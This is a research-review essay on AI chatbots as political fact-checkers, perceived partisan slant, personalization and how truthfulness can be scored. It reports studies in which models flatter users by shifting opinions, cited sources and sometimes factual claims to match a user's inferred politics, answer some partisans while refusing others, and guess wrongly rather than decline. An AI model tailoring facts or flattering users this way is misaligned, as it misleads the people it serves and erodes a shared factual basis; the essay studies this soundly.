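In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by Grok or by a chatbot from the AI search company Perplexity, sometimes naming the chatbot. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew the chatbot's name, their reactions divided along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity.

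These were fact-checks rather than long arguments, so politics can matter even when a chatbot isn't trying to change anyone's opinion. Grok's name alone seems to have made people wary, presumably because they already associate it with Musk, while Perplexity has no comparable political reputation. This favours the explanation based on what people have heard about the source, although argument may still make a difference.

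### When an AI seems more neutral than people do

Politics can also work in an AI's favour. In an experiment by Hegemann, described on the LSE USAPP blog (2025), participants saw invented social media posts with randomly chosen fact-checks or none. AI fact-checks could reduce Republicans' engagement with false posts by other Republicans more than traditional ones. Hegemann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which, for people with little trust in news organizations, warning labels from an unnamed AI worked better than labels from other sources.

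A likely explanation is that many conservatives already distrusted fact-checking sites such as Snopes but had no particular distrust of a generic AI. If so, the advantage depends on people still seeing AI as politically neutral. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's unwarned group, most people had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, but Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against them.

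### Why an accurate answer can look slanted

Americans see most chatbots as slanted on questions of values. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 LLMs from eight companies, and 10,007 Americans made 180,126 pairwise comparisons of the answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's. Models from Musk's xAI seemed the second most slanted.

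In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round that included models released by late summer 2025. This time Grok seemed the most left-leaning, and even Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five major models. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers that leaned their own way higher than the other party did. But both parties and independents thought unslanted answers were much better than slanted ones.

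These ratings measure perceived slant, the political lean that readers see in an answer, which may be unrelated to factual errors. The researchers chose questions that depend on values, such as whether the US should keep the death penalty. One of Alibaba's models answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness", a claim that factual records can't confirm or refute, and readers saw the answer as left-leaning.

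On factual questions, perceived slant could be a poor guide to what needs fixing. Hall told Harrison that a factually correct answer may not always seem neutral, and that people might even see bias in the tone of "I'll just tell you facts". The researchers planned to test this with questions that have clear factual answers. If right-wing attacks have been more frequent since 2016, an accurate answer will suit Anna better than Ben, and Ben may well call it left-leaning. A company that adjusted the answer until Ben saw no slant would make it less accurate.

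A neutral answer can also be plainly wrong. *AI's Political Architecture* recounts that in February 2024 someone asked Google's Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Gemini replied that both were bad and that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer, but companies still have a commercial reason to hedge. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, readers trusted the answers more and were more willing to consider using the model. This preference for neutrality is harmless when the question is about values, but it would also reward companies whose chatbots sound undecided about settled facts.

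### Choosing a chatbot by its politics

People can avoid a chatbot they consider hostile by asking another one. In He and colleagues' second experiment, 293 people saw the two lists of outlets and chose one chatbot for all eight headlines. Most liberals (88.8%) chose the left-leaning chatbot, and most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one.

Most moderates (75.4%) also chose the left-leaning chatbot, perhaps because they knew or trusted more of its outlets, so those figures don't necessarily mean that liberals were more partisan than conservatives. Liberals were 13 percentage points more likely than moderates to choose it, while conservatives were 40 points less likely. Compared with moderates, then, politics influenced conservatives more, although liberals could have exceeded moderates by 25 points at most.

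Conservatives who chose the right-leaning chatbot got slightly less accurate answers than the left-leaning one gave. Across the two experiments, the right-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 80% to 86% of true headlines, and the left-leaning one 88% to 91%. The gap was smaller for false headlines. Both chatbots drew on fact-checking sites, which probably kept their answers from differing more. A chatbot that relied only on partisan outlets might be much less accurate.

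On X, users can tag Grok or Perplexity's chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault and colleagues found that users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the opposite was true for Perplexity. Both chatbots answer on X, so the platform's overall mix of users can't explain this difference. But users may not have chosen a chatbot for political reasons. Grok is X's own assistant, and people who think of asking Perplexity may also differ from Grok's users in age or education.

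If people do choose chatbots by politics, they probably rely more on a chatbot's reputation than on its answers. Republicans favoured Grok even though American readers judged its answers on political questions to be among the most left-leaning. Both chatbots were also more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Republicans who choose Grok expecting answers that support their views may become annoyed with it, as Musk did.

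The choice of chatbot still affects the answer people get. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On another 13.6%, or about one in seven, one chatbot rated the post true and the other rated it false. In most of the remaining cases, at least one presumably gave a mixed or uncertain verdict.

### How good are Grok's fact-checks?

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Renault and colleagues compared the chatbots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's replies on X matched a fact-checker's rating 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly, rather than through X, did about as well as the fact-checkers.

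A revised version from September 2026, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), reports better results for Grok. Across 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the three fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Some of the improvement may come from testing a different version of Grok rather than from the extra posts. These figures also measure agreement rather than accuracy, and when professionals agree with each other only about 60% of the time, a chatbot can disagree with many of their ratings without being worse than they are.

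Breaking news is harder to check because reliable reports may not exist yet. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from June 2025 and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers about the war. Users who asked about the same footage at different times could get different verdicts.

Users also get little help in judging the answers. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, a tenth of those that contained phrases such as "is this true". Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. When an answer names no source, readers who can't check the claim must rely mostly on their opinion of Grok, which may be political.

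Grok often tells people that a post is true. It judged 51.4% of the 19,042 posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true, and the share was almost the same for posts about politics and government, at 52.0%. Wack and Warren had one of Perplexity's models check a sample. Where that model could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Most of these verdicts therefore don't depend on which company's chatbot a person prefers, though both could be making the same mistakes.

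### Does asking Grok mean believing it?

Renault and colleagues first counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, which was 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. Their September 2026 revision lowers the count to 1,555,275. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 17.8% of 169,137 exchanges with Grok were aimed at verifying something. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the *Asking Grok* sample covers March to May 2025 and all languages, and an LLM sorted the requests by purpose.

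Some of these requests are not sincere. Ben might tag Grok under Anna's post because he wants to know whether it is true, or because he wants her followers to see it corrected. Wack and Warren used an LLM to sort the requests they studied, and it classified 24.4% as rhetorical or containing no question. Bobek and colleagues found that people who used Grok more than once asked it to take part in a debate in 18.6% of their requests, compared with 10.3% for people who used it once. Anyone hoping to embarrass an opponent usually reaches few people, because the median reply from Grok had 44 views and no likes.

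Bobek and colleagues also found that 76.8% of users had asked Grok something only once, and concluded that its adoption is "widespread but shallow". That may be too strong, because they used a random sample of Grok's replies. Renault and colleagues' first figures imply some 22 million interactions with the two chatbots in about seven months, so Bobek and colleagues probably saw only a small fraction of each user's questions. Someone who asked Grok ten questions could easily appear in their data only once.

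None of the studies of requests on X recorded whether people believed the replies. Republicans' preference for Grok is evidence of which AI they ask, but they might still reject an answer they dislike, as Musk did. To find out, researchers would have to ask users what they thought of a claim before and after Grok replied. They would also need to include people who only read the exchange, since they didn't choose to ask Grok.

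### What happens to checks that both sides accept?

X also has Community Notes, in which users, and now sometimes AI, write corrections. X displays the notes that contributors with different rating histories find helpful. A displayed note therefore has some support from people who usually disagree, whereas Grok can reply without anyone's approval.

Posts that people ask Grok about rarely display a note. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample, 84.4% had no note at all and only 3.3% displayed one. Notes are also slow. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the median time from a post's publication to its first helpful note was 21 hours, while Grok typically answered within three minutes of being asked. For 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a helpful note, users had asked Grok before the note appeared.

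Grok may also be drawing people away from writing Community Notes. The news site Indicator reports on a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how Community Notes would have developed if X had never introduced Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, requests for notes, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below that projection. The projection assumes that the earlier trend would have continued, and something else that changed at the same time could explain the shortfall. Bobek and colleagues found that posts that drew more questions to Grok were about as likely as others to get a helpful note, but that comparison wouldn't detect a decline across the whole platform.

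If Grok is replacing notes, Anna and Ben may get faster answers but lose a source they could both accept. Ben has more reason to believe a note that people on his side helped approve than an answer from a chatbot Anna chose.

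## Do AI systems give different answers to different people?

If Ben doubts an answer because Anna chose the chatbot, he can ask it the question himself. If he gets the same answer, they at least have the same claim to argue about. But chatbots now remember facts about their users and react to hints in what users say, so he may get a different answer. Each could then think that a neutral machine agrees with them. Many people already choose like-minded chatbots, as He and colleagues found, but they know they made that choice. Users may never notice that a chatbot adapts its answers, because they don't see what it tells other people.

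The harm depends on what changes. If the chatbot explains a finding to Anna in a chatty tone and to Ben in a dry one, it has still told them the same thing. If it cites different newspapers to each, they share a claim but may reject each other's evidence for it. It might also give them different opinions about gun control. The worst case is telling Anna that the right has committed more attacks since 2016 and telling Ben that the left has. There is good evidence that opinions and sources change with the user. Stated facts can change too, but this seems less common on political questions. Few researchers have measured tone separately.

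### Opinions

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (April 2026), Törnberg and Schimmel collected 30,990 responses from six LLMs to questions about politics and policy. They varied only what the prompt said about the person asking. Some prompts began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", some described the asker as a progressive Democrat instead, and others contained only the question.

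When the asker gave no identity, the models' answers were closer to those of Democratic voters than Republican voters on 70–77% of the 500 survey questions that most divide the two parties, depending on the model. That share rose to 85–93% when the asker identified as a progressive Democrat and fell to 14–43% when the asker identified as a conservative Republican. Answers moved about eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat, partly because they had little room to move further left. The models may also have treated unidentified askers as left-leaning. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked what an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time.

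The models may have taken the Republican label as a request to answer like a Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel doubt that this is the whole explanation, partly because the models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right. But if all the models ended up in roughly the same place, those that started furthest left would have moved furthest whether or not this was the whole explanation. The experiment also doesn't show that the models' factual answers change, because it measured the views they expressed.

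Few users state their party before asking a question. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used 7,500 scripted conversations that were closer to ordinary use, in which users revealed their views on a topic through small talk and then asked about it. When they asked whether abortion should be legal, GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers. On a scale from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal), those answers averaged 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives.

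A chatbot can also treat people differently by answering some and refusing others. Claude Opus 4.8 gave strongly conservative users an opinion on abortion 35% of the time and everyone else 3% of the time. Google's Gemma 4 never gave one. Counting refusals as moderate answers would make both systems look neutral on average and hide the difference.

A model that ignores a user's political label may still follow the user's opinions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately in 13 models and found that some reacted more to labels and others more to opinions. When a user gave both, the answer usually shifted by less than the sum of the two separate effects.

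### Sources

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's memory of a user changes the sources it cites. Hagar gave three OpenAI and three Anthropic models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, such as whether fraud was likely to play a role. For each question, the models' search tool always returned the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that promoted a falsehood or conspiracy theory. The model had either no memory of the user or a short one, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." Hagar ran each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials.

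| What the model remembered | Average change in its citations |
|---|---|
| The user likes a certain publisher | That publisher was among the first three sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often |
| The user is a Republican | One right-leaning source replaced a left-leaning one in about a fifth of answers |
| The user is a Democrat | Slight shift to the left, possibly due to chance |
| The user distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about the election's integrity | Similar shift to the right as for a Republican, and 6.3 points more answers cited the false or conspiratorial article |

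A memory that the user kept a houseplant made no detectable difference, so the content of the memory mattered. The user's job had no clear effect on the models' answers, although professors tend to be Democrats and real estate brokers tend to be Republicans.

Models differed widely around the 6.3-point average. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false or conspiratorial article in 24% of answers with no memory and in 54% with the memory about distrust. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26% to 20%, which could be chance, and the OpenAI models never cited such an article. The memory combined distrust of the media with an interest in a theory about the election, so we can't tell which of the two affected the answers.

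Hagar recorded which articles the models cited, but not how the models presented them. An answer might cite a conspiracy article to refute it, which could help a user with a theory about the election. So the experiment shows that two people can get different sources for the same question, but not that they get different facts. Commercial chatbots may also behave differently from the models tested, because they build up many memories over time and use their own instructions and search tools.

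### Facts

Timoneda's conversations about climate change are a better test of whether AI systems change their factual claims depending on the user. A score of 10 meant an answer described warming as caused by humans and serious. Five of the six systems averaged more than 9.4 even with strong sceptics, though Gemma took a position in only about half of its answers to sceptics. Grok 4.3 averaged 9.6 with users who had revealed nothing about themselves and 6.8 with strong sceptics. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is. About a quarter called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated, so Grok sometimes made different factual claims to sceptics.

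Grok's average was also lower, at 8.4, with users who strongly accepted the science. Agreeing with the user can't explain that drop, so it may not explain all of the larger drop with sceptics.

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. On factual questions, it usually means accepting a user's false belief. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four models multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, and added a claim supporting a tempting wrong answer. The models often switched to the wrong answer when the user made the claim, but did so far more often when the prompt attributed it to an apparently credible source, such as an expert. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly followed the source.

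That suggests the models weren't only trying to please the user. They also followed the user about as often when told only a private grader would see the answer. Shapira and colleagues think models generally revise their answers based on what is in the prompt, and give too much weight to a user's unsupported claims.

Making a model less sycophantic could also make it worse at accepting corrections. On a mix of true and false suggestions, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and a credible source's answer 98% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 21% and 27%. Opus was much harder to mislead, but it ignored many good corrections. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy had a similar side effect.

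Anna and Ben could therefore get different answers without telling the chatbot anything about their politics. If Anna mentions a think tank's count of attacks and Ben mentions a commentator he calls an expert, the chatbot may agree with both. Different answers would be reasonable if one of them had supplied better evidence, but the chatbot may be relying on Ben's description of the commentator.

Other experiments found that users can change factual answers. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three models on questions based on real web searches, and all three gave some wrong answers that matched a user's mistaken belief. Instructing one model, Qwen, to resist such beliefs raised its share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), a user who objects without offering another answer can make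 a model abandon a correct answer, but such objections don't get it to fix a wrong one. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that models which adapt to a user's history sometimes give false answers that fit that history, even if the user doesn't state a false belief when asking.

None of this shows how often Anna and Ben would hear different facts about political violence. Most of these tests used ordinary factual questions, and Shapira and colleagues deliberately chose tempting wrong answers. On climate change, most systems gave sceptics the same facts as everyone else, perhaps because the scientific consensus is so well known. Their answers may shift more easily when the question is about a disputed count of attacks.

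### The case for citing sources people already trust

Adapting an answer could also help a true claim reach people who would otherwise reject it. Suppose the chatbot tells Ben that the right has been more violent, which he thinks is only 10% likely, and cites a report. In the model used earlier, he should raise that to 41% if he thinks the report's publisher is 90% likely to be reliable, but only to 13% if he thinks it is 20% likely. *Processing political misinformation* reports that people care more about whether a correction's source seems trustworthy than about whether it is expert, and suggests using members of their own party as sources.

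In October 2021, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues spent nearly $100,000 showing YouTube users a 27-second advert made from Fox News clips in which Donald Trump recommended the Covid vaccine (*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, 2023). They estimated that it led to 103 extra vaccinations in the average county where the advert ran, or about 104,000 in total. That is roughly one per dollar, which would be very cheap, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. The trial compared the advert with no advert, so it doesn't show that Trump persuaded people better than a doctor would have. The effect seemed larger in counties where Trump had less support, which would be surprising if the advert worked because people trusted him.

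People may trust a messenger from their own party more without accepting much more of the message. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* is about proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Hearing from a Republican rather than a Democrat raised Republicans' trust in the messenger by about 1.0 point on a scale from 0 to 10, but raised their support for the idea by only 0.4 points. The results for Democrats were similar when the messenger was from their own party.

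People don't always need to trust the messenger, since the AI conversations that Costello and colleagues tested also worked on people with little trust in AI. Good evidence may therefore matter more than a familiar source, though these participants may still have trusted the facts the AI gave them.

### When would tailoring be legitimate?

Tailoring sources seems defensible if the chatbot settles the factual answer without considering the user's politics, then decides how to support it. Anna and Ben should hear the same count of attacks, with the same confidence and the same caveats about definitions. If new evidence from Ben changes the chatbot's answer, the same evidence from Anna should change it in the same way.

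The source also has to be reliable on the question, not just one the user likes. Choosing it to suit the user makes it weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose Ben trusts five publishers, each of which he thinks is 90% likely to be reliable, and the chatbot will cite whichever one supports its claim. If their errors are independent, there is a 53% chance that at least one of the five would make the claim even if it were false. If Ben knew the chatbot had picked the report this way, his credence in the claim should rise only to 0.17, not 0.41. The chatbot should therefore tell him if the other four disagree, and include the best evidence, no matter who published it.

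An answer can mislead Ben by leaving out inconvenient facts, even if everything in it is true. Fu and colleagues had a panel of LLMs flag responses that omitted one side's facts or arguments while presenting the other's. Developers could run a similar check on pairs of answers written for different users.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's published rules for its models, tells models not to steer users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". It also says that personalization shouldn't override any rule above the lowest level of authority, including the rule to take an objective point of view. So a model that remembers a user's political party shouldn't let it slant an answer, though the user can still ask to hear one side's case. OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow these rules yet, and Timoneda found that GPT-5.5, a later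 model, gave liberals and conservatives different opinions on abortion. Timoneda also points out that the rules don't say how a model should treat someone whose politics it has inferred.

Users should also be able to see when a chatbot has adapted an answer and ask for the version that a stranger would get. Ben might prefer to read a report from a publisher he trusts, and that does little harm if he knows why the chatbot chose it. When he and Anna want to settle an argument, they can turn off the chatbot's memory, start new conversations and paste in the same neutrally worded question. They should each do this several times, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same person by chance.

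## How can an AI's truthfulness be scored when the graders disagree?

To score a chatbot's truthfulness, graders have to decide whether each of hundreds or thousands of answers is right, and the score will convince only people who accept how the graders decided. Almost everyone agrees on how to check some claims, but for others, people disagree about how to check the claim as much as about whether it is true.

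### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics comes closest to having a shared test. With a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Anyone can run the program without having to trust the proof's author or even understand the proof.

In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes how OpenAI obtained the method, but people can check the proof without settling that dispute or trusting either side.

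The program checks only the statement it was given. OpenAI's theorem was about fluids with an outside force. The case without one needed a separate proof, which Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released in November, according to the mathematician Terence Tao. A reader who hears that AI "solved Navier–Stokes" still relies on experts to confirm that the formal statement matches the headline. Experts can usually do this because the statement is far shorter than the proof.

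Checked proofs also avoid the problem, raised in *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), that graders need to understand a topic at least as well as the AI they are grading. In 2021 a group of human experts could beat AI on almost any question. That may no longer be true, but a formal proof is much easier to check than to find. Some scientific claims are similar, since a laboratory can test an AI's prediction about a protein without knowing how the AI made it. But proofs and experiments can't establish how many political attacks have taken place since 2016.

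### Forecasts that come due

Suppose a chatbot says a bill has a 70% chance of passing before July. The main attraction of scoring forecasts like this is that Anna and Ben can agree on what counts as passing, and where to look up the result, before either knows whose side it will favour.

One forecast can't show much, because a 70% chance allows for the bill to fail. Over many forecasts, a common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If an AI makes ten claims, says 0.9 each time, and seven turn out to be true, its score is:

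(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25

If it says 0.7 each time, its score is:

(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21

The second AI is no better than the first at telling which claims are true, but its confidence matches its record. Saying 0.5 every time would score 0.25, the same as the first AI, so the first AI's overconfidence cancelled all the gain it could have made over that.

More generally, if a share p of the claims are true and the AI always states the same probability q, the Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the penalty for poor calibration. An AI can reduce the second only by telling true claims from false ones. An AI that gave 0.95 to the seven true claims and 0.05 to the three false ones would score 0.0025. An AI that always says 0.7 is perfectly calibrated here, but it doesn't help a user decide which claims to believe.

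Brier scores are comparable only between AIs that answered the same questions, since an AI can score well by forecasting near-certain events, such as sunrises. The graders must also agree on what happened. If Anna's newspaper reports that eight of the ten claims came true and Ben's reports six, an AI that said 0.7 each time scores 0.17 by her count and 0.25 by his. Most of what people ask chatbots is about the past or present, and an AI that forecasts votes in Congress well may still be bad at counting past attacks.

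### Facts with a recorded answer

The usual way to score an AI on known facts is to compare its answers with a fixed key. An early example is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. Its 817 questions mostly target popular misconceptions and superstitions. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse because they were better at imitating what people write. For example, Evans and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, would say that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. TruthfulQA is less informative today because its questions and answers have been public for years, and new models may have learned them in training.

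A current test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used an AI agent to write 6,000 hard questions from what they considered authoritative sources, on subjects such as law, health and software. Models must answer without searching the web and are told that declining to answer is better than being wrong. Another LLM grades the answers. For example, the answer key gives 24.8 for the heating value of a type of coke, and the grader should mark "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

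Artificial Analysis also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which measures wrong guesses. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it is the share the model gets wrong instead of declining or giving a partial answer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. On the current version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%.

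A model with a high guessing rate can still be right most of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it gets about 12% of the questions wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly. A model that answered only 30% correctly and guessed wrong on 4% of the rest would make fewer than three false statements per hundred questions. It would be the better model by a strict definition of truthfulness, though most users would probably prefer Claude.

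Whether Claude or the imaginary model ranks higher depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer lost three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The imaginary model would overtake Claude only if each wrong answer lost more than about five points. That penalty might be reasonable for drug doses but would be excessive for film trivia, so graders who agree about every answer can still disagree about which AI is the most truthful. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

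Answer keys also contain mistakes. For the version released in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised questions that were ambiguous or had errors, and removed others that had become too easy or were already public. Leaked answers don't seem to be a major problem in the new version, since the 86 models tested at its launch did no better on its published questions than on its private ones.

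The bigger limitation is that a good answer key leaves out the questions people argue about. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions with a single short answer. Their question-writing agent changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask about a case that the Privy Council, a British court, decided in 2020. It dropped a question about a copper mine's output as too ambiguous to repair. This makes the scores more reliable, but even a perfect score would then show little about how an AI handles questions about political violence. Ben also may not accept the key's sources.

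### Summaries of mixed evidence

Graders can't look up the answers to many questions. Economists, for example, disagree about whether minimum wage laws reduce employment, and they can disagree without any of them making an obvious mistake. Evans and colleagues propose that graders look for "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false.

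Graders would make two separate judgements. They would first judge how likely the statement is to be false, using everything now known, including evidence that emerged after the AI made it. Then they would judge whether an AI could have known better at the time. One way is to compare the statement with what other AI systems say in the same situation. Suppose a sales chatbot claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. If nearly every other sales chatbot would have described the hats more accurately, or said that it didn't know, the claim was negligent. The chatbot's poor quality would not excuse the claim, because companies could then escape blame by using weak systems.

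Comparing AI systems fails when they all make the same mistake, which Kim and colleagues' results suggest is a real possibility. Evans and colleagues suggest graders could build their own AI to compare with the others. That would be expensive, and the graders' AI might share the mistake.

When the evidence is mixed, graders can penalize overconfidence without deciding who is right. They can mark a chatbot down for stating flatly that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment, but allow it to say that this seems to be so and that many people disagree. Evans and colleagues would even let an AI say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it adds that almost every scientist disagrees. They want AI systems to be free to explore unpopular views because the consensus is sometimes wrong. The obvious danger is that chatbots will fill every answer with caveats. Evans and colleagues expect users to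 prefer chatbots that don't. That seems likely for questions about cooking, but less likely when the answers offend people.

A more serious objection is that people disagree about what is controversial. Anna may think the count of right-wing attacks is settled, while Ben thinks it is as open as the minimum wage question. Graders who agree with Anna will let the chatbot simply state the count, while graders who agree with Ben will consider it negligent to do so without a caveat. Evans and colleagues count a question as settled if it is uncontroversial among the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly. That rightly excludes people who have read only the headlines, but Ben may reply that the thorough investigators all come from the same few universities.

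A chatbot can partly avoid this by reporting who disagrees and why, as it can when experts are divided. But Anna and Ben may still disagree about whether a given critic should have been mentioned.

### Scoring a summary without deciding who is right

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested how well three LLMs report political parties' positions, using official voting guides from the 2025 German and Dutch elections. A party's supporters and opponents can agree on what its position is, even if they disagree about whether it is good. The researchers gave each model a passage stating a party's position on an issue and asked it to describe that position. In other versions of the test, they removed the passage, made it vague, or added another that contradicted it.

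In the German tests, the models averaged 97% with a clear passage, 86% with none, 85% with a vague one and 80% with contradictory ones. Placing the right passage among irrelevant ones made almost no difference. With contradictory passages, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash often went with whichever came first, so a user would not have known that the evidence conflicted. They didn't do this in the Dutch tests.

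When models are given no passage to answer from, their scores depend heavily on what graders want. GPT-5.4 always declined to state the party's position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen usually admitted that the evidence was missing, but often went on to answer from memory. When they did, Claude gave the party's real position 93% of the time and Qwen 79%. A grader with an answer key would give Claude credit for most of these answers, but Peters and colleagues marked them down because the models had gone beyond the evidence they were given. That seems right for a service that promises to answer from official documents, but too strict for a general chatbot that says it is relying on memory.

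Three other LLMs graded the answers, but they only described each one, for example by saying whether it took a definite position. A separate rule then determined whether a definite position was appropriate, given the evidence. People who disagree with the rule can change it and recalculate the scores without grading the answers again.

Graders can still disagree about the descriptions themselves. They agreed least about whether an answer had softened a party's language. On a common measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, they reached 0.79 on that question and at least 0.97 on the other four questions about impartiality. No humans checked the LLM graders' work in the study, so some of their agreement could reflect shared mistakes.

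Peters and colleagues count a small unsupported detail as heavily as an invented central argument. Evans and colleagues suggest a formula that would give more weight to serious falsehoods. Each statement gets an accuracy from 0 to 1, and its penalty is (1 − accuracy)^a. Four statements with an accuracy of 0.75 are together as bad as one complete falsehood if a is 1, but only a quarter as bad if a is 2. The choice of a is also a value judgment, and reasonable graders could disagree about it.

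### When the answer turns on a word

Evans and colleagues give the example "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true if "biggest" means tallest but false if it means largest in volume. They propose that graders score each reading and weight each score by how likely listeners are to understand the statement that way.

This method could score the same statement about political violence differently for Anna and Ben, even if they agree on all the facts. Suppose a chatbot says that the right has been "more violent", and the graders rate the statement's accuracy at 0.9 if that means more attacks and 0.2 if it means more damage to property. If 80% of Anna's friends would think of attacks and the rest of property damage, the statement scores 0.76 for them. If only 30% of Ben's friends would think of attacks, it scores 0.41. With a pass mark of 0.5, the statement would count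 as true for Anna's friends but false for Ben's.

The easiest solution is for the chatbot to say what it is counting. Evans and colleagues also suggest using one process to decide what a statement means and another to decide whether it is true. This would make it harder for a grader to interpret one politician's "no" literally and another's as "hardly any".

### How the format of a question changes the result

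Words such as "biased" and "neutral" are harder to score, because people have no agreed count to check them against. In the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked several AI models political questions from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. The models had to answer in at most 30 words, and a reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model, which The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies as GPT-5.5, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings.

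A critic reran the test on two of the models and got similar results with the Post's instructions, but very different ones without them.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's results | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Rerun without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
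| As above, and without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe if fewer than 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. One fringe question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Schaul reports that Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest. The Post's method counts that as balance, though most Republicans would probably not recognize the argument as their side's.

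When the critic checked the last set of answers for any preference between the two sides, 73% leaned at least slightly left, so the drop from 80% to 16% doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is neutral. Someone could call either 16% or 73% of the same answers biased, depending on whether they define bias as leaving out one side's arguments or preferring the other's. LLMs did most of the grading in the rerun, though the critic checked samples by hand.

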